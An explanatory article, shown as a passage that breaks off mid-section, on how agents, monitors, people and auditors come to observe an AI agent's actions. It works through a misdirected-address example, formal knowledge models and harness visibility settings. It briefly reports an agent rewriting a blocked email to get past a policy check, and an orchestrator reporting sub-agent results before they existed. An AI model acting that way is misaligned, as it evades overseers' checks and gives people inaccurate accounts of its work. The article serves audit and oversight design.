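# Who observed an AI agent's action: logs, visibility and audit in multi-agent systems

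## What does it mean for a party to have observed an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software, for example by searching databases, editing files, sending messages or making payments, often with little supervision. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task among themselves, while people set the task, approve some of the steps and are responsible for the result. These participants may receive different amounts of information about the same action. Another agent may receive a message containing the full result or only a sentence about it. A person may click past it on a screen, and a company whose server carried the message may store a log entry that nobody reads. Each of these parties saw the action in some sense, so who observed it depends on what counts as observing.

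### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM, or large language model, takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can only write a request to open a database or send an email. This request is called a tool call, and it contains the name of a tool ("send email") and its arguments (the recipient, the subject, the text).

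The harness is the software that turns the request into an action. At each step it assembles text for the model to read, sends it, carries out any tool call in the reply, and adds the tool's output to the text for the next step. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agents, every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. The harness usually also writes the record of the run.

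A model's context is the text it receives at one step, and it is the only part of the run's history that the model can read at that step. Contexts have a maximum length, so when a run grows too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary or drops old tool outputs. Anthropic therefore keeps a separate log of each session outside the context, from which the harness can fetch earlier events. An agent may read a street address at step 3 and have no trace of it in its context at step 40, although the log still contains it. A log entry thus does not prove that the agent could read that entry at a given step.

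An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and delegates the parts to other agents, each with its own context. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but it also means the orchestrator sees only a small fraction of what its sub-agents read and did.

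### A misdirected address

Suppose a retailer uses agents to answer its customers. Ms Price writes to ask where her parcel will arrive. The orchestrator asks a records agent to look up her order and a mail agent to write the reply. The records agent gets one digit of the order number wrong and opens another customer's order, Mr Hall's. It saves that order in a shared file, then reports to the orchestrator that it has found the order and where the file is. The mail agent opens the file and copies the delivery address into an email to Ms Price. A human supervisor, who must approve all outgoing mail, approves the email. An outside company delivers it, and Ms Price now has Mr Hall's home address.

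A party, in what follows, is any agent, automated monitor, person or organisation that may have seen an action. The retailer's system has at least these:

| Party | What it could see |
|---|---|
| The acting agent (the records agent for the lookup, the mail agent for the email) | Its own context, with the output of its tool calls |
| The orchestrator | The instructions it gave, the reports it got back, and the shared file if it opens it |
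| Peer agents | Shared files and any messages addressed to them, but not one another's contexts |
| Automated monitors | Whatever the retailer routes to them, for instance the text of every outgoing email |
| The user, Ms Price | Her own question and the reply |
| The operator's staff | The supervisor has the approval screen; the engineers have the logs |
| The model provider | The text of each call to the model, which runs on its servers |
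| The outside service, here the delivery company | The email that it carries, and nothing of the lookup |
| The auditor | The records that survive |

Mr Hall, whom the error concerns most, saw none of it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic difference in access between these parties. The deployer, meaning the entity that runs an AI system and serves it to users, generally has access to all of the agent's outputs. The provider of an outside tool knows only the outputs that concern its own service. For example, an email delivery company can establish that an email left at 10:02 but cannot explain why it contained the wrong address.

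In the retailer's case, two organisations share the deployer's role. The retailer, as operator, runs the harness and the agents. The model provider runs the model and may keep its own copy of each call. That copy would contain Mr Hall's address, which passed through the mail agent's context, but it would contain the supervisor's approval only if the harness wrote that into a context too. Chan points out in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper of the same name, that when people run agents on their own hardware, there may be no deployer with access to the inputs and outputs.

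### Four stages of observing

Observing an action has four stages, which we call access, delivery, notice and understanding. A party can reach one stage without reaching the next, and proof of an earlier stage is weak evidence for a later one.

Access means that the party could have seen the action. The orchestrator had access to Mr Hall's order because it could have opened the file at the location the records agent had reported, but it did not open it. Engineers often build agents to work this way. Anthropic, for example, describes agents that hold only references, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and load the data when a task calls for it. People and companies also leave access unused. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer can in principle read everything that goes into an agent but may decide against collecting or storing it, out of respect for users' privacy. The retailer's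 engineers could have read the mail agent's transcript (the record of its run) that afternoon, but did not.

Delivery means that the action, or a report of it, reached the party. The text entered an agent's context, or it appeared on a person's screen or in their inbox. The mail agent passed this stage because its context held both Ms Price's name, from her question, and Mr Hall's name, from the file. Delivery is the last stage that a log can record directly, because a harness can store the exact text it passed to the model and an approval screen can store the exact page it displayed.

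Notice means that the party attended to what it received. A supervisor with forty emails in the queue may approve one without reading as far as the address. For a model, the word has a narrower meaning here, which is that text in the context affected what the model wrote. This makes no claim about experience. Text can be in the context without having that effect. Anthropic reports that a model's ability to recall information from its context declines as the context grows, an effect known as "context rot", and that the decline appears in all models, though more gently in some. So the mail agent can have two different names in its context and still write a reply that treats them as one customer's. If it had written "the name on this order does not match", an auditor would know that the mismatch had affected its output. Because it wrote nothing like that, the auditor cannot tell whether the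 second name had no effect or had one that never showed in the text.

Understanding means that the party grasped what the action meant. The supervisor might have read the address twice and still approved the email, since nothing on the screen connected that address with Mr Hall. What a party understands depends heavily on what else it has seen. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor whose record lacks the first attempt cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. Likewise, a person who sees only the second version approves what looks like a routine email.

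Records are weakest as evidence of what a person understood when they approved an agent's action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) compares two kinds of evidence that a person approved an email, a confirmation logged by the agent's own interface and a permission issued by a separate authorization server for that recipient and that attachment. The permission is much better evidence of what the person approved, but neither record shows what the person understood.

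In the retailer's case, Ms Price was probably the first party to understand the disclosure, because she knows her own address. But she understood it only after the email arrived, and she knew nothing of the database query that had caused it. The stages apply to one action at a time, so a party can be at the fourth stage for the email and below the first for the query. The line between notice and understanding is the hardest of the three to draw, for people as well as for models.

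### Who did it, and who saw it

Most writing on agent records is about responsibility for actions. Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. The goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues say that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The retailer, for example, could hire an excellent auditor and still not achieve accountability, because its system lacks auditability: it never stored which order the records agent had opened.

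The audit verdict they want covers the action, its context, its compliance with policy, the responsible component or chain of components, and the protection of the record against changes, which correspond to their five dimensions of auditability. It does not cover who observed the action. Some observers will still appear in the chain of responsibility, such as the supervisor, because the email could not be sent without approval. The chain does not include an engineer who happened to read the mail agent's transcript before the email went out and let it pass, or a monitor that sent an alert to an inbox nobody reads. Neither wrote or sent the email, so a complete answer to "who did it?" can omit them, but the retailer, a regulator and Mr Hall would all have reason to ask about them.

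Only a party that saw the action in time could have stopped it. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices any of them. An intervention may also have to reach sub-agents that the agent started, since these may continue to run, and Chan and colleagues add that methods for detecting the creation of sub-agents are lacking. Seeing the action in time is also not enough if the party cannot recognise the error. The delivery company had the email before Ms Price did, but it had no way to know whose address it was carrying. The supervisor saw the email beforehand and had the authority to stop it, and could have caught the error if the screen had shown the name on the order. Knowing that the supervisor "saw" the email is therefore of little use in assigning blame without knowing which stage the supervisor reached.

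Duties to report also depend on knowledge. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data must notify the authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. One misdirected address may well fall under that exception, though the retailer must still document the breach. For a more serious leak, the 72 hours would start when the retailer became aware of it, whichever agent made the mistake. A complaint from Ms Price with the email attached would make the retailer aware, but it is much less clear whether a line in a transcript that no employee has opened would do so.

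In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's agent sends an email, and the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a relevant log. Each log covers only what passed through the system that wrote it. The gateway's log can show that an email went out to a certain recipient, and the authorization server's log can show whether a signed-in person had permitted it. When the agent's interface logs a confirmation under a user's account, the record shows only that somebody, or something, confirmed under that account. In the retailer's case, the delivery company's records are good evidence that the email was sent, but they don't cover the lookup. For the lookup, the auditor has the records agent's transcript, perhaps a log kept by the database, and perhaps the model provider's copy of the calls.

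*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the task of keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, which here is the retailer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems trace evidence and record their own execution, found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls, but that few link these records across agents. The retailer's auditor would probably have to match two transcripts, an approval record and another company's delivery log by hand. These records would contain a good deal about what reached each party but very little about what anyone noticed.

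## How do formal models describe who observed an action?

Computer scientists studied this question long before language models existed, at first for processors that exchange messages over a network and later for planning programs that must take other participants' knowledge into account. Their models reduce a system like the retailer's to a sequence of events and a rule for which party sees which part of each event, which together determine what every party knows, including what it knows about the knowledge of others. In this technical sense, a party knows a fact, roughly, if the information that has reached it rules out every alternative. In the retailer's case, the orchestrator knew that the records agent had opened an order, but not whose.

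### Types of action and classes of observer

An action language is a formal notation for describing which actions exist, when each is possible and what it changes, so that a program can compute a plan's outcome. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015) extended such notation to settings with several agents in *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*. Their language, mA+, can also describe who observes each action.

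In the running example, three people, A, B and C, are in a room with a locked box that has a coin inside. A has the key. She wants to find out which side of the coin faces up, and she wants B to know that she has found out without C learning anything about it. So she distracts C, signals to B to look at the box, opens it and peeks inside. B now knows that A knows which side faces up, although B has not seen the coin. C still believes that nobody knows which side it is.

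mA+ has three types of action. A world-altering action changes a fact about the world, as when A opens the box or the mail agent sends an email. A sensing action, such as peeking into the box or the records agent's lookup, leaves the world unchanged and gives information to those who observe it closely. An announcement passes a statement on to others, as when the records agent reports that it has found the order. Each action belongs to exactly one type, so a designer would have to split a database query that also updates a "last opened" field into two actions.

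For each action, every party falls into one of three classes. A full observer learns that the action occurred and what its result was, a partial observer learns only that it occurred, and an oblivious party learns neither. The type of the action limits which classes are available:

| Type of action | Example at the retailer | Full observer | Partial observer | Oblivious party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
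| World-altering | The mail agent sends the email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sensing | The records agent looks up the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Announcement | The records agent reports to the orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In mA+, world-altering actions have no partial observers because their outcomes are fixed. Anyone who sees A open the box also knows that the box is now open. This fits tool calls poorly, since an orchestrator may see that the mail agent called the "send email" tool without seeing the recipient. The restriction also has an odd consequence in one of Baral and colleagues' examples, where a blind person who flips a light switch has to be classed as oblivious to his own action because he cannot see the effect.

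The update model, an older formalism from dynamic epistemic logic (the logic of how knowledge changes), can describe the orchestrator's position better. It lists the events that may have happened and marks which ones each party cannot tell apart. The orchestrator could then be unsure whether the event was an email to Ms Price or to somebody else. Baral and colleagues chose the coarser scheme because update models greatly increase the number of possible actions, which makes it hard for a program to search for a plan.

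In mA+, the designer assigns the classes with two kinds of rule. "X observes *a* if φ" makes X a full observer of action *a* whenever condition φ holds, and "X aware_of *a* if φ" makes X a partial observer. A party that no rule covers is oblivious. In *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP*, Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) state this default explicitly for a later version of the language.

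The conditions depend on the state of the world when the action happens, so one action can change who observes the next. When A distracts C, the condition "C is looking" becomes false, and C misses the peek. In another example, A opens a communication channel to B, which makes B a full observer when A reads a secret file. If nobody has distracted C, he is a partial observer of the reading. An operator can similarly change who observes later actions by adding an agent to a shared channel or muting a notification.

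### What each party believes after the lookup

The orchestrator in the retailer's case heard about the lookup from a report, which mA+ would treat as a separate announcement. To keep to a single action, suppose instead that the harness shows the orchestrator the name of each tool call as it happens, without the output. Three rules then describe the lookup:

```
lookup determines hall
records_agent observes lookup
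orchestrator aware_of lookup if watching
```

Here "hall" means "the file holds Mr Hall's order", and "watching" means the harness is showing tool calls to the orchestrator. No rule mentions the supervisor, so the supervisor is oblivious.

The language represents uncertainty by possible worlds. Suppose that before the lookup none of the three parties knows whose order the file will hold. Each of them then considers two worlds possible, one with Mr Hall's order and one with Ms Price's. The lookup adds a copy of both worlds for the parties that saw something. In the copy, the records agent can tell the two worlds apart. The orchestrator still cannot, but in both of them the records agent has its answer. The supervisor's beliefs continue to point to the original pair of worlds, in which no lookup has taken place. The result is this:

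| Party | Class | What it believes about the file | What it believes about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Full observer | It holds Mr Hall's order | The orchestrator knows that the records agent has the answer but does not have it itself, and the supervisor has noticed nothing |
| Orchestrator | Partial observer | It may hold either customer's order | The records agent knows whose order it is, and the supervisor believes that nobody does |
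| Supervisor | Oblivious party | It may hold either customer's order | Nobody knows whose order it is |

The last column is the hard one to get right by hand. *E-PDDL* (Fabiano, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) proposes a common input format for planning programs of this kind. The paper discusses a language in which the designer must spell out every change of belief, and warns that the designer can easily omit or misstate a link such as "the watchers know that he knows, but do not know themselves". With mA+, the designer writes only the classes, and the nested beliefs follow from them.

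The supervisor's belief that nobody knows was true before the lookup and is false after it, which is why the table has "believes" instead of "knows". Burigana and colleagues explain that logicians require knowledge to be true but allow a belief to be false, as long as the party's beliefs are consistent with one another. An oblivious party is therefore often worse off than one that only lacks information, because it keeps relying on a belief that was true until the action it missed.

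The table also depends on what the parties already believe. Baral and colleagues prove their result for sensing actions only for cases where no full or partial observer already has a belief about the fact in question. The retailer's orchestrator had asked for Ms Price's order and had good reason to assume that the file would hold it. Under the same update, an orchestrator that starts with this assumption ends up believing that the records agent has seen Ms Price's order. It has learned nothing about the file, but its assumption now looks confirmed because an agent it trusts has checked.

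The records agent probably made the same assumption, and the language cannot handle this case. When a full observer starts with a wrong belief, the update removes the only world the observer still considered possible and leaves none. Baral and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the correction of wrong beliefs to other work. Their model describes well how an observer resolves an open question, but it cannot describe an agent that expects one customer's order and receives another's, whether or not the agent notices the difference. A full observer in mA+ passes all four stages of observing at once.

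### Runs that look the same

In mA+, a designer supplies the classes. Another approach is to derive what each party knows from what it sees. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, does this by comparing runs. A run is a sequence of steps, each with a set of facts that hold at that step. A party can see only certain facts, and its projection of the run is the sequence that remains when all other facts are deleted. Two runs are indistinguishable to a party up to step *k* if their projections up to that step are identical. The party knows a statement at step *k* exactly when the statement holds at step *k* in every possible run that is indistinguishable from the actual one.

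In symbols, write obs(*w*, *k*) for what the party has seen of run *w* up to step *k*. Then:

Party knows φ at (*w*, *k*) ⇔ φ holds at (*w′*, *k*) for every run *w′* with obs(*w′*, *k*) = obs(*w*, *k*)

One of Bollig's examples has two participants and only two possible runs, and it fits the lookup closely:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | The orchestrator sees | The records agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
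| 1 | The order number has a wrong digit | The order number is right | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | The lookup starts | The lookup starts | "Lookup started" | "Lookup started" |
| 3 | Mr Hall's order comes back | Ms Price's order comes back | Nothing | The order |

At step 3, the records agent knows which run it is in because its projections of the two runs differ, but the orchestrator doesn't because its projections are the same. The orchestrator does know that the records agent knows whose order it has, since this is true in both runs. The orchestrator is therefore a partial observer, as in mA+, although no rule here names that class.

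The supervisor sees nothing in either run but, by the definition, still knows that a lookup took place, because both possible runs contain one. The supervisor is ignorant of the lookup only if we add a third possible run, in which the orchestrator answers Ms Price without a lookup. What a party knows thus depends on which runs we admit as possible, as well as on what the party sees. A supervisor who knows how the system works can infer a good deal from very little. Whereas mA+ gives an oblivious supervisor a false belief, the definition by runs leaves the supervisor without knowledge, since a false belief cannot count as knowledge.

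Bollig applies the definition to hidden errors. A system is diagnosable if an observer who cannot see an error when it happens will eventually know that it happened. This requires that in every run with an error, the observer eventually sees something that they would not see in any clean run. If every customer who received a stranger's address complained, and no other customer did, the retailer would learn of each such mistake. But if some customers said nothing, a run with the mistake could look the same as a clean one forever. Bollig also gives a system in which the observer always finds out about the error eventually, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

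When a complete finite model of the system exists, a program can do this reasoning automatically. Bollig shows how to construct a monitor that reads one party's observations and determines, at each step, whether that party knows a given fact. An auditor could in principle run such a monitor over a log. For agents built on language models, however, the system model would be incomplete, because nobody can list every run that such an agent might produce. If the model leaves out a possible run, the monitor may report that a party knew something it did not know.

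The same definition works for a group. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know it. One member may know a fact and another may know what follows from it, so neither can reach the conclusion alone. In the retailer's case, the delivery company could know that a certain address went to Ms Price, and the records agent could know that the address was Mr Hall's. Together, these facts show that Mr Hall's address was disclosed to Ms Price. An auditor who collects all parties' records is in the position of the hypothetical person in the definition, and so learns at best what the group could have known by pooling its information. It would be a mistake to attribute that knowledge to any one member.

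### Chains of messages

Clocks on different machines may disagree, and timestamps are then weak evidence of which event came first. In 1978 Leslie Lamport proposed an order that doesn't depend on clocks. One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same process, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they have no order in this sense, and neither can have influenced the other.

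Chandy and Misra (1986), in *How processes learn*, connected this order with knowledge. They considered systems whose processes communicate only by messages. Like Bollig, they said that a process knows a fact if the fact holds in all computations that look the same to that process. Their main result is that if the records agent does not know a fact at first, and the orchestrator later knows that the records agent knows it, then a chain of messages must have led from the records agent to the orchestrator in between, possibly through other processes. With more parties, the chain becomes longer. For the supervisor to know that the orchestrator knows that the records agent knows, messages must lead from the records agent to the orchestrator and then to the supervisor.

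Suppose the records agent opened Mr Hall's order but could have opened Ms Price's instead, and no chain leads from that lookup to the supervisor. Then there is another possible sequence of events in which the agent opened Ms Price's order. Events that depended on the lookup may differ in that sequence, but every event at the supervisor's end is the same. Because the supervisor can't tell the two sequences apart, it cannot know that the agent opened Mr Hall's order.

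An auditor can use this result to rule parties out. If no chain of messages led from an action to a party by a certain time, that party did not know of the action at that time. But the existence of a chain does not prove that the party knew. In the example, a chain led from the lookup to the supervisor through the shared file, the mail agent and the approval screen. (The model has no shared files, so the file has to count as a process that receives what one agent writes and sends it to whoever reads it.) The supervisor still did not know that the address belonged to Mr Hall, because the screen would have looked just as ordinary if the address had been Ms Price's.

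Chandy and Misra also show that when a fact depends only on one process, other processes must be unsure of its value while it changes. A monitor that displays an agent's current state will therefore sometimes be out of date, however often the agent reports. They also show that one process can never know that another has failed, because a failed process sends no messages and its silence looks the same as a delay. In this model, an orchestrator that has heard nothing from a sub-agent for ten minutes cannot tell whether the sub-agent has crashed or is still working.

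In practice engineers use time-outs, which assume a limit on how long a message or task can take. With such a limit, a party can learn of an event from the absence of a message. Bollig's definition allows for this, because every party counts the steps and may notice that nothing appeared at a step where something should have. Chandy and Misra say that most of their results do not carry over once the model includes time. An auditor who wants to use the absence of a message chain as proof that a party did not know of an event must first make sure that the party could not have inferred it from the passage of time.

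### Common knowledge over an unreliable channel

Some tasks require more than each party knowing a fact. Halpern and Moses describe a hierarchy of levels of group knowledge. At the lowest level relevant here, everyone in the group knows the fact. At the next, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if all of these infinitely many levels hold.

An old puzzle shows that the levels make a practical difference. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father now says in front of both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice concludes from Bob's answer that he sees mud on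 her, since otherwise he would have known that he was the muddy one. When the father asks again, she can say yes, and so can Bob by the same reasoning. If the father had told each of them privately, the same statement would not have helped them. Likewise, a log showing that the same text entered two agents' contexts does not show that either agent knew the other had received it.

The coordinated attack problem concerns whether parties can create common knowledge by sending messages. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, so neither will attack unless sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

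General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so A would not attack. B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. Now A knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and then A cannot tell whether that last message arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can give the generals common knowledge of the plan, where both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

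Halpern and Moses turn this into a proof that no scheme of messages, however clever, can guarantee a joint attack. It proceeds by the number of messages delivered before the attack:

1. With no message delivered, B has never heard of the plan, and a joint attack is impossible.
2. Assume that *k* delivered messages are not enough, and suppose for the sake of argument that *k* + 1 are.
3. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost.
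4. The scheme guarantees that the generals attack together, so the other general must also attack without having received the last message.
5. The last message therefore made no difference, and *k* messages were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

The possibility of losing a message is enough to prevent the attack, even though every message in the story arrives. Halpern and Moses also show that whenever the generals do attack under a correct scheme, the attack must be common knowledge between them, so they fail to coordinate because they cannot reach common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited*, a later paper, generalizes this result to show that when communication is not guaranteed, it cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it. Reliable delivery alone is not enough either. Chandy and Misra prove that common knowledge can be neither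 gained nor lost in their message-passing systems, and Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to simultaneity, which practical distributed systems cannot guarantee.

This result conflicts with mA+, in which a single announcement creates common belief among all its full observers. The models differ because Baral and colleagues assume that full observers know of one another, as people do when they hear a shout in the same room. Agents on a network have no such shared setting. They can still have common knowledge from the start, since Halpern and Moses include whatever knowledge every participant is guaranteed to have by being in the system. A rule that the operator sets before the run could qualify, if it is installed in every agent and every agent can rely on that.

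Suppose one of the retailer's agents must refund an order and another must cancel its delivery, and both must act at the same moment or not at all. No number of confirmations between them can guarantee this if a confirmation may fail to arrive. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that parties can often attain. These are enough when the actions need only happen eventually or within a fixed time of each other, which is acceptable for most business processes. An auditor can use one delivered confirmation to show that A knew that B knew, and a second to show that B knew this about A, but no series of such messages can establish that the two agents were fully aware of each other's knowledge.

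### What the models assume

All of these models make simplifying assumptions, and a model's conclusions may fail for the retailer if those assumptions are false there. The main assumptions are listed below.

1. Observers know one another's status. In mA+ the records agent and the orchestrator both know that the supervisor is oblivious. Update models relax this, because they allow a party to be mistaken about which event took place, including about who was watching.

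2. No message gets lost. An announcement in mA+ reaches all of its observers at once. Chandy and Misra require that every message received was sent, but they do not require that every message sent arrives. Halpern and Moses make possible loss the centre of their analysis.

3. Memory is perfect. Bollig's definition compares everything a party has seen since the start, so whatever it once knew, it will always know to have been the case. An agent whose harness has dropped older text from its context does not meet this condition. Halpern and Moses allow for forgetting, since a party's view may be any function of its history, including one that drops the beginning. Chandy and Misra say that most of their results still hold if one compares the current states of processes instead of their full histories. Bollig's asynchronous variant removes only the shared count of steps.

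4. Inference is unlimited. A party knows everything that follows from what it has seen, however long the reasoning. Halpern and Moses mention an alternative, in which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. This is closer to what an auditor can check in an agent's context.

5. There are no hidden channels. If an engineer telephoned the supervisor about the wrong address, the supervisor would know of it without any chain of messages in the system. None of these models relaxes this assumption. A modeller who learns of the telephone call can only add it as one more message.

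6. Reports are true, and those who receive them believe them. This is an assumption of mA+ alone. In the definitions based on runs, a report is just an event, and the receiver learns only what holds in every run in which the same report would have arrived. If the records agent reports "order found" whether or not it has opened the right order, the orchestrator cannot learn from that report that the order was Ms Price's.

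## What decides which agents and people can see an action?

In the formal models, a designer specifies who observes each action, but operators of working agent systems don't have to. In those systems, the visibility of a tool call depends on settings that engineers often choose for other reasons, such as keeping contexts short or interrupting people less. An agent sees only what the harness puts in its context. What people and companies can see depends on file permissions, screens, contracts and accounts.

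Most harnesses build on the same loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes it for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and for similar systems. The harness keeps a single list of messages for the run. It starts the list with the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the user's request, then adds every tool call and its result.

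An agent that receives the whole list is a full observer of those calls, at least up to the stage of delivery, and an agent that receives none of it is oblivious to them. Ways of connecting agents differ mainly in how much of the list one agent's harness passes to the next.

### Shared conversations and handoffs

The simplest arrangement is one conversation that all agents read. If the harness appends every tool call and result to the conversation, all participants are full observers of every action. People can take part too. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes threads that employees share with agents, which lets any of them continue work that another has started. But a thread may hold only what its participants post. If the records agent posts "I have found the order" and its database query stays in its own context, the other participants are only partial observers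 of the query.

In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, which takes over. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a software library for building agents), explains that a handoff appears to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". By default, the new agent receives the entire previous conversation. A developer can change this with an input filter, a function that modifies the history the new agent receives. The library includes a filter that removes all tool calls from the history.

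If the retailer had built its system this way, and the records agent handed Ms Price's conversation to the mail agent, the mail agent would by default receive the order number that the records agent typed and the order it retrieved. If Ms Price had given her order number in her question, the mail agent could compare the two numbers and find the wrong digit. With the filter, the query and the order are removed from the history, so the mail agent can learn about the lookup only from what the records agent wrote in plain text. The mail agent is a partial observer of the lookup if the records agent wrote "I have found the order", and oblivious if it wrote nothing about it.

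Developers have ordinary reasons to use such filters. *Multi Agent*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute to the evaluation software Inspect, recommends removing tool calls from a handoff so that the receiving agent does not get confused about which tools it has. Inspect can also filter what the receiving agent sends back, adding only the last message of its history to the shared conversation. Agents that read the conversation afterwards will not see any tool call which that message leaves out.

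Vapi, which sells software for voice agents, lets developers pass the next agent all messages, a chosen number of the most recent ones, or none. With the second option, an agent's class depends on how recently an action took place. If the number is ten, the next agent may be a full observer of a lookup four messages back and oblivious to one fifteen messages back.

A handoff also passes history in only one direction. The mail agent may see everything the records agent did, but the records agent has no record of the email unless the conversation later returns to that agent.

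### Sub-agents that return only a final message

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an orchestrator can delegate work to sub-agents. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a sub-agent receives a written instruction from the orchestrator, its own system prompt, its tool definitions and normally the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the orchestrator's earlier conversation or tool results. Only the sub-agent's final message returns to the orchestrator, which cannot see the sub-agent's tool calls unless that message mentions them.

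Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, by default down to three layers below the main agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that only the top-level sub-agent's summary returns to the main conversation. If a sub-agent in the third layer types a wrong digit, the orchestrator can learn of it only if three successive reports mention the error. The orchestrator may then summarise again when it answers the user.

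A fork is an exception because this kind of sub-agent starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so it can see everything in the orchestrator's context up to that point. The fork's own tool calls are not added to the orchestrator's context, so the orchestrator may have no record of what the fork has done since.

Even the final message may not arrive exactly as the sub-agent wrote it. Recent versions of Claude Code scan it for text that imitates the harness's markers and insert a backslash into any they find. For some matches, they also add a warning line at the top of the message. According to Anthropic, the scan never removes or rewords the sub-agent's text. An auditor who wants to prove what the orchestrator received should use the copy recorded on the orchestrator's side, because the last entry in the sub-agent's transcript may lack the warning.

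Timing also affects what an orchestrator can see. Sub-agents now run in the background by default, so the orchestrator first learns only that the work has started and receives the report in a later turn. Anthropic notes that in versions before 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a background sub-agent that had not finished. An orchestrator's statement that a sub-agent found something is therefore weak evidence that the orchestrator received any finding, and an auditor should look for the delivered report.

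The operator can see more than the orchestrator. The SDK includes the sub-agents' messages in the stream it sends to the operator's program, and tags each message with an identifier for the tool call that started the sub-agent. Claude Code also saves each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file. The retailer's engineers could therefore read the full record of a lookup even though their orchestrator had seen only one sentence of it.

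### Mailboxes, task lists and shared files

Agents can also exchange information without passing it through an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which one agent leads a team of others. Each agent has its own context and a mailbox stored as a file on disk. Teammates do not receive the lead's earlier conversation.

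Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written the message to the recipient's mailbox file. The report does not prove delivery, because the text has not yet entered the recipient's context. Claude Code normally delivers the message without further action by either agent, but it deletes entries that do not fit the expected format. In one operating mode, an automated monitor also reviews each message before delivery. If the monitor blocks a message, it has seen the full text, but the recipient never receives the message or learns that it existed.

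To inform the whole team, an agent has to send each member a separate message. No teammate can learn from these messages alone that the others have the same information, as when the father in the muddy-foreheads puzzle speaks to each person in private.

Teams can also share a task list that marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. An agent that sees "look up the order" marked "completed" is a partial observer of the lookup, because it learns that the lookup happened but not what the result was. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks agents whose tasks depend on it. The blocked agents are like the oblivious supervisor in mA+, who still believes something that is no longer true.

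A shared file shows its readers the result of an action but not the action. The retailer's mail agent read Mr Hall's order in the shared file, but the file did not show which number the records agent had typed. None of the classes in mA+ fits such a reader well. A file also keeps only its latest contents unless something stores the older versions. Anthropic advises against letting two teammates edit the same file because one may overwrite the other's work. An agent that opens the file afterwards cannot see the work that was overwritten.

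### Remote agents and outside tools

When an agent works with one from another organisation, the other agent's inner steps are usually hidden on purpose. This is a design principle of the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different makers could work together. Under the protocol, a remote agent publishes a description of what it can do, accepts a task and returns messages and results, but does not have to reveal its plans, memory or tools.

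Suppose the retailer's orchestrator asks a courier's agent to redirect a parcel. The courier's agent may query a depot, look up a driver and change a route, then send back one line confirming the new address. The orchestrator observes its own request and the reply, but none of the tool calls in between. The courier's agent can't see how the orchestrator got the address. The retailer's logs can't supply the courier's missing steps, so an auditor would need the courier's records.

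The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, divides information in a similar way. A server that offers a tool receives the call and its arguments, while the conversation that led to the call stays with the harness unless the agent copies parts of it into the arguments. When an agent calls a tool on another company's server, that company therefore sees the call and little else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how agents get permission to act, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

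### What an agent loses from its context

An agent can fully observe an action and later have nothing about the action left in its context, because the harness shortens a context that grows too long.

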